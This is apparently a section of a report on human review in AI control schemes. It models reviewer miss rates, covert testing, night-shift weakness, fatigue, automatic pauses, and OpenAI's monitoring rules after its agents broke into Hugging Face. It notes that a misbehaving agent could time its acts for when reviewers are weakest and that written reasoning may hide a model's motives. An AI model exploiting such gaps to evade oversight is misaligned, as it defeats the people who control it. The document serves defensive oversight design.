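If reviewers miss a share m of harmful cases, their chance of catching all of n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching all of 59 cases is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A team that catches all 59 can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. With 58 cases the chance is 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

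The base rate limits how quickly a company can collect these cases. In the earlier example, nine of the month's 1,009 alerts were real. Adding nine planted cases a month would raise the share of harmful alerts from 0.9% to 1.8%, which is still fairly realistic.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss | Months with no misses, at nine cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
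| 20% or more | 14 | 22 | 1.6 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 3.2 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 6.6 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 33 |

Planting one case for every 30 alerts would supply 59 cases in under two months. But about 4% of alerts would then be harmful, so reviewers would probably do better than usual. The company might accept this for a quick first estimate.

A good team can easily fail the 59-case test, since a team with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59. A miss therefore does not prove that the team's miss rate is above 5%, and the company should continue testing instead of discarding the result and restarting until it gets a perfect run. The cases must also differ from each other. If all 59 are versions of the same file upload, a perfect score would show that reviewers recognise that upload, but would be little evidence that they can catch sabotage in a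 program's code.

The company should also plan for planted sessions that never reach a reviewer. If the automated monitor flags 90% of planted sessions, the test team needs to plant about 66 to produce 59 alerts. The sessions that raise no alert are failures of the monitoring system as a whole, but not of its reviewers.

Averaging the miss rate across shifts can hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of harmful cases on both the day and evening shifts and 40% at night. If each shift has the same number of harmful cases, the average miss rate is 20%, but an AI agent that can choose when to act can do so at night, when reviewers miss 40%. The company should therefore report the miss rate for the worst shift as well as the average.

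Reporting results by shift takes much more data. Ruling out a 5% miss rate on each of three shifts would require 177 cases, or nearly 20 months at nine a month. If the company instead divides 60 cases equally among the shifts, and one shift catches all 20 of its cases, the company can rule out only miss rates above 14% for that shift.

The worst shift's result will also look bad partly by chance. If all three shifts truly miss 20% of cases, and each receives 20 cases, the worst of them will miss about 28% on average. If the night shift does worst, the company should retest it on new cases before blaming the team. If it does badly again, the problem is probably real.

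### Consent and the Linux "hypocrite commits"

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota covertly tested whether the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, would notice flawed code. Under false names, they submitted a few small changes, which they called "hypocrite commits", that seemed to fix minor bugs but would have introduced security weaknesses. The researchers said they warned the maintainers before any of the flawed changes could enter the kernel.

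The maintainers had not agreed to take part, and the university's ethics board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects. In April 2021, after the same research group sent a different set of doubtful changes, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university. Maintainers then re-examined hundreds of the university's earlier changes, most of which were sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

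The test was a good measurement in some ways, because reviewers met the cases in their ordinary work, without warning and among many honest submissions. But nobody in charge of the project had approved it, and no insider was ready to stop it if something went wrong. It also burdened people who gained nothing from it, many of them volunteers. An AI company should not use outside projects in this way, even to test whether its own staff would catch an agent submitting malicious code to them.

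Reviewers can consent to covert tests without knowing when they will happen. When hiring reviewers, a company could explain that planted cases appear throughout the year and who will see the results. Airport screeners already work under a similar arrangement. Permanent testing may make reviewers more careful, but as long as the testing continues, the company keeps that benefit and the scores still reflect normal work.

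The company should also promise not to punish anyone for a single miss. Punishment would be unfair on so little evidence, and it would make a warning from a colleague much more valuable. Reviewers should hear the result of each planted case soon after it ends, including when they got it right, since the case may be one of the few confirmed harmful ones they see that month.

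## Recalculating a control scheme with realistic monitors

An automated monitor that flags 90% of harmful acts leads to 90% of them being stopped only if people respond perfectly to every alert. A reviewer must open the alert before the harm is complete and recognise the harm, and somebody must then halt the agent. So

chance of stopping a harmful act = flagged × seen in time × recognised × acted on.

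With illustrative values of 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.90, the product is 48%, compared with 90% if the three human steps are perfect. The human values are not especially pessimistic. Airport screeners found about 86% of fake threats, guards at US federal buildings found about half of the planted items, and only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so 0.70 for recognition is well within the observed range.

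Each value is a share of the cases that passed the previous step. "Recognised", for example, is the share of harmful acts that reviewers recognise among those whose alerts they opened in time. This definition makes the multiplication correct even if the steps affect one another. Figures from other sets of cases can be too low or too high. A test that includes acts the monitor fails to flag would make recognition look too low, because those acts are probably the subtlest. An announced test during office hours would probably make it look too high.

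### Which step to improve

The table changes one value at a time and leaves the other three alone.

| Step | Value | Chance of stopping the act if this step were perfect | Chance if this value fell by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.90 | 54% | 43% |
| Seen in time | 0.85 | 57% | 43% |
| Recognised | 0.70 | 69% | 41% |
| Acted on | 0.90 | 54% | 43% |

Recognition is the weakest step and has the most room for improvement. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.78 would help as much as an automated monitor that never missed anything. An AI company's engineers may still prefer to work on the automated monitor, because they know how to measure and improve it.

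Reviewers who only read alerts can't push the chance above 90%, and any mistake they make lowers it. They mainly help by preventing needless stops. If software halted every agent it flagged, there would be about 1,000 needless stops a month in the earlier example.

The value for "seen in time" depends on the harm as well as the staff. It is zero for an upload that takes four seconds, which makes the product zero. It may be close to 1 for an agent that weakens a program's security checks over several days, which makes the product 57%. A company should therefore do the calculation separately for each main type of harm.

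Uncertainty in the inputs also makes the result uncertain. If reviewers recognised 14 of 20 planted cases, the estimated recognition rate is 0.70, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.46 to 0.88. The chance of stopping an act would then be between 31% and 61%.

The calculation so far covers a single act. If an agent needs three harmful acts to do serious damage, and each has an independent 48% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 86%. But reviewers who fail to recognise a kind of act once will often fail again. Suppose the agent's acts are all of one kind, and reviewers always recognise 70% of kinds and never recognise the rest. The chance of catching at least one act then falls to 68%, and even a hundred acts would not raise it above 70%.

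### Why the average misleads

Suppose reviewers recognise 85% of harmful acts by day and 55% at night. If half the acts happen at each time, average recognition is 70% and the formula still gives a 48% chance of stopping an act. But the chance is 59% by day and 38% at night.

The other human steps probably get worse at night too, since fewer people are on duty and those with authority may be asleep. In this table, each human value has the same average as in the original example.

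| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Seen in time | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Recognised | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Acted on | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Chance of stopping the act | 69% | 32% |

The true average is now 50%, slightly better than the 48% from multiplying the averages, because the good values occur together. The figure is lower for an agent that acts at night. If agents misbehave at a steady rate and conditions are as bad at all times outside business hours as they are at night, the average is 43%, since those hours make up 70% of the week.

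The 43% figure is a fair summary for ordinary mistakes, which can happen at any hour. For deliberate misconduct, 32% is the safer figure, because the agent may choose when to act.

### When more escalation means less safety

Workload connects the steps. A more sensitive automated monitor flags more harmful acts but also sends reviewers more alerts, so they may open some too late and read others less carefully. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), the independent researcher Emre Turan models this with a reviewer whose reliability falls once the load exceeds a fixed capacity:

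r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of actions they have reviewed and C is their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. Their chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points per action, to 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

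Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying a program. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, escalated those at or above a threshold and let the rest run. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one overloads the reviewer. The best threshold is somewhere in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions that get through if the software escalates everything | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Best escalation rate |
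|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating about a third fewer actions lets through 42% of dangerous actions instead of 57%. But no human reviewers took part, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve. The benefit of escalating less follows from that assumption. He acknowledges this and proposes a study with real reviewers.

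The labels are another weakness, because one person, Turan, decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous. When a language model labelled them while playing three kinds of reviewer, it called 45 actions safe as the "cautious" reviewer and 87 as the "pragmatic" one. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) needed approval or blocking, compared with 0.9% of alerts in the earlier example, so the percentages can't be applied to an ordinary alert queue.

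The order of the actions also matters. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the queue, about 52% of them would get through at full escalation, according to the formula. The published figure is 57%, presumably because more of them came late in the queue. If the reviewer could read all 83 dangerous actions first, 37% would get through, a lower share than at the best escalation rate. Sorting alerts by severity might therefore help as much as sending fewer alerts, provided the software can identify the severe ones.

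Evidence about real people does not settle how reliability changes as a reviewer handles more cases. The English breast-screening experts did not detect fewer cancers late in a long run of cases. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, but they started far below the perfect reliability that Turan assumes for a fresh reviewer.

Even if the curve is right, it matters mainly to overloaded teams. Suppose a reviewer recognises 70% of harmful acts when fresh, has a capacity of 25 alerts per shift and loses reliability as Turan's formula predicts. At 30 alerts per shift, the chance of stopping a harmful act stays at 48%. It falls to 43% at 48 alerts and 23% at 125. A company that already limits its reviewers to about 30 alerts would gain almost nothing by escalating less.

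### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

A fail-closed default helps when nobody answers an alert, because the agent has to stop and wait. OpenAI has moved towards this since its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

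OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, these pages go out around the clock. The company was also working on software to terminate an evaluation automatically if nobody responds within a short time.

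Halting the agents should now be quick. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails, so agents cannot keep running without a way to stop them.

Issuing an alert and having a person judge it now account for nearly all the delay. Each takes thirty minutes, and in that hour an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions. Cutting the halt from 35 seconds to five would prevent three actions.

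Most usefully, the new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under this rule, if the alert had counted as severe, the responders of 27 June would have had to pause the evaluation unless they could show that the alert was a false positive.

But "false positive" is ambiguous, as the interviews with security analysts showed. The June alert correctly reported a port sweep, but responders who thought this was normal for a hacking test might still have called it a false positive. OpenAI could address this ambiguity by requiring a pause unless responders can show that somebody had authorised the activity.

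### What automatic pauses gain and cost

In the original example, reviewers do not open 15% of alerts in time. Suppose the software instead pauses the agent in those cases until someone has read the alert. The value for "seen in time" rises to 1, and the chance of stopping a harmful act rises from 48% to 57%. The chance would be 62% if nobody ever restarted the paused work, but reviewers will restart some harmful agents by mistake.

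The software could also pause the agent at every alert, before anyone reads it. A reviewer who recognises the harm then only has to leave the agent paused, so "acted on" rises to 1 as well, at least if nobody presses for a restart. Adding OpenAI's burden of proof would help with doubtful cases. If reviewers are unsure about half of the harmful acts they would otherwise miss, and leave those agents paused, recognition effectively rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

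The table uses the earlier month with ten harmful sessions and 1,000 false alerts.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a harmful act | Harmful sessions stopped, of ten | Harmless sessions that the software pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents continue until someone stops them | 48% | 4.8 | 0 |
| Software pauses agents whose alerts nobody opens in time | 57% | 5.7 | 150 |
| Software pauses agents at every alert | 63% | 6.3 | 1,000 |
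| As above, and doubtful cases stay paused | 77% | 7.7 | 1,000, some for much longer |

If the company pauses agents only when nobody opens the alert, it will make about five needless pauses a day. If each lasts four hours, the agents lose 600 hours of running time a month. The company would interrupt about 176 harmless sessions for each extra harmful one it stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the agents could do. It probably is if they can reach the company's most valuable secrets, but not if they only format spreadsheets.

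Limiting automatic pauses to severe alerts means far fewer needless pauses for each extra harmful session stopped. Suppose the automated monitor marks 100 alerts as severe, including six of the nine real ones. If the system pauses the agents behind the 15% of severe alerts that nobody opens in time, it would interrupt 14 harmless sessions and stop 0.57 more harmful ones on average. That is about 25 needless pauses for each extra harmful session stopped, a seventh of the previous figure. The size of the reduction depends on how well the monitor ranks alerts.

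These calculations assume that the pause comes before the harm is complete, so they do not apply to harms that take only a few seconds.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user, who may continue if the alert was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less, but it did not publish how often the pauses were needless. The user, who most wants the work finished, also decides whether to restart it, which may be acceptable for small mistakes but is a poor safeguard against serious ones.

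### Automate the stop, support the reviewer or escalate less

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI stated its end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company already stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on its November safeguards. This is a sensible place to start, because those models should never be online and a reviewer has little to judge.

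The calculation also favours automation in less clear-cut cases. Suppose a company sets a stricter threshold for automatic stops, so that the software catches only 60% of harmful acts but makes 100 needless stops a month instead of 1,000. That is still more than the 48% of harmful acts stopped in the original example. Software also works equally well at night and is not under pressure to please colleagues.

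The best objection is that the company may not know the software's true hit rate. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. If the true hit rate were 40% instead of 60%, automatic stops would do worse than the reviewers in the example, and a company without reviewers or auditors might never find out. A lower hit rate would also hurt a scheme with reviewers, but people who investigate alerts sometimes notice things the software was not designed to detect.

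Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents gradually weakens the skills the work requires. They ask developers to add pauses for thought and interfaces that help people keep track of what an agent is doing. They also ask organisations that use agents to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and help them maintain their skills.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach similar conclusions from fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They list four conditions for effective oversight: overseers must know what the system can do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and intervene in time. Someone with a pause button, for example, also needs to be able to tell when to press it. Passi and Singh recommend making people responsible for oversight only if they also get the time, training, authority and expertise to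 intervene. Otherwise, they may be blamed for failures they could not have prevented.

If such changes brought the night values in the earlier table up to the day values, the chance of stopping an act at night would rise from 32% to 69%. Nobody has shown that the changes would have an effect close to this size. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and Passi and Singh did not measure how many failures better conditions would prevent.

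A more basic problem is that careful review takes time. Passi and Singh acknowledge that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. A company under pressure to work quickly may keep its reviewers but remove the pauses that made their reviews useful.

Escalating less would leave more time for each review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says safety researchers are concerned about failures such as oversight becoming saturated faster than people can intervene. Software can probably take over many decisions on routine work safely, as OpenAI's Auto-review already does with most approval requests.

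The best objection to escalating less comes from Turan's own results on hard cases. His software could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too, and a stronger language model improved the scoring only modestly. If such software escalates less, it will misjudge some dangerous actions as safe and allow them without review. Turan deliberately chose difficult actions, so the problem is worse for unusual requests than for everyday ones.

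A company can use different approaches for different decisions. Software can pause an agent on fairly weak evidence because a pause is usually easy to reverse. Restarting a harmful agent may be irreversible, so a person should decide, but that decision can often wait until morning. In the earlier example, pausing agents at night and leaving the restart decision to the day shift would raise the chance of stopping a night-time act from 32% to 73%. If the software paused only the agents behind severe alerts, and those included two-thirds of the real alerts, the chance would be 59%.

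With 100 severe alerts a month, this would cause about two needless pauses a night. Researchers would lose some running time, but the company would no longer depend on a tired person to make its hardest decisions overnight. It would still need somebody on call for systems it cannot safely pause.

### What a control plan should state about its reviewers

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover operational practices as well as technical safeguards, so a description of the reviewers would fit there.

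The plan "a human reviews severe alerts" is too vague to put into the formula. The invented examples below show what a more useful plan might contain.

| Subject | Too vague | Specific enough to use |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | People monitor agents around the clock | One reviewer is on duty at all hours, and two from 8am to 6pm |
| Speed | Reviewers respond promptly | Reviewers open 95% of severe alerts within ten minutes by day and 75% at night |
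| Recognition | Reviewers have expert training | In covert tests over six months, reviewers recognised 17 of 20 harmful cases by day and 11 of 20 at night |
| Workload | The number of alerts is manageable | Nobody reads more than 30 alerts per shift, and the software pauses low-priority agents when the queue exceeds that |
| Authority | Staff can stop an agent | Any reviewer may stop any run, and only a security manager outside the research team may restart it |
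| No answer | The team escalates unanswered alerts | The software pauses the agent if nobody answers a severe alert within five minutes |
| Needless pauses | False alarms are rare | Last month the software paused 14 harmless sessions for an average of four hours |

The plan should report the number of test cases as well as the percentage. It should also record who ran the tests and whether that person's budget or promotion depended on the outcome. If the company has changed the alert threshold to reduce interruptions, the plan should give the monitor's hit rate before and after the change.

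The plan should include an estimate of how quickly an agent could complete each serious type of harm. If a harm would take a few seconds, the plan should specify the safeguard that prevents it without a reviewer, and the calculation should leave the reviewer out.

Finally, the plan should specify which changes would make its figures out of date. A team that loses four of its 15 people or starts monitoring a more capable model may perform quite differently from the team that took the tests. After such a change, the company should retest its reviewers and use more cautious values until it has the results.
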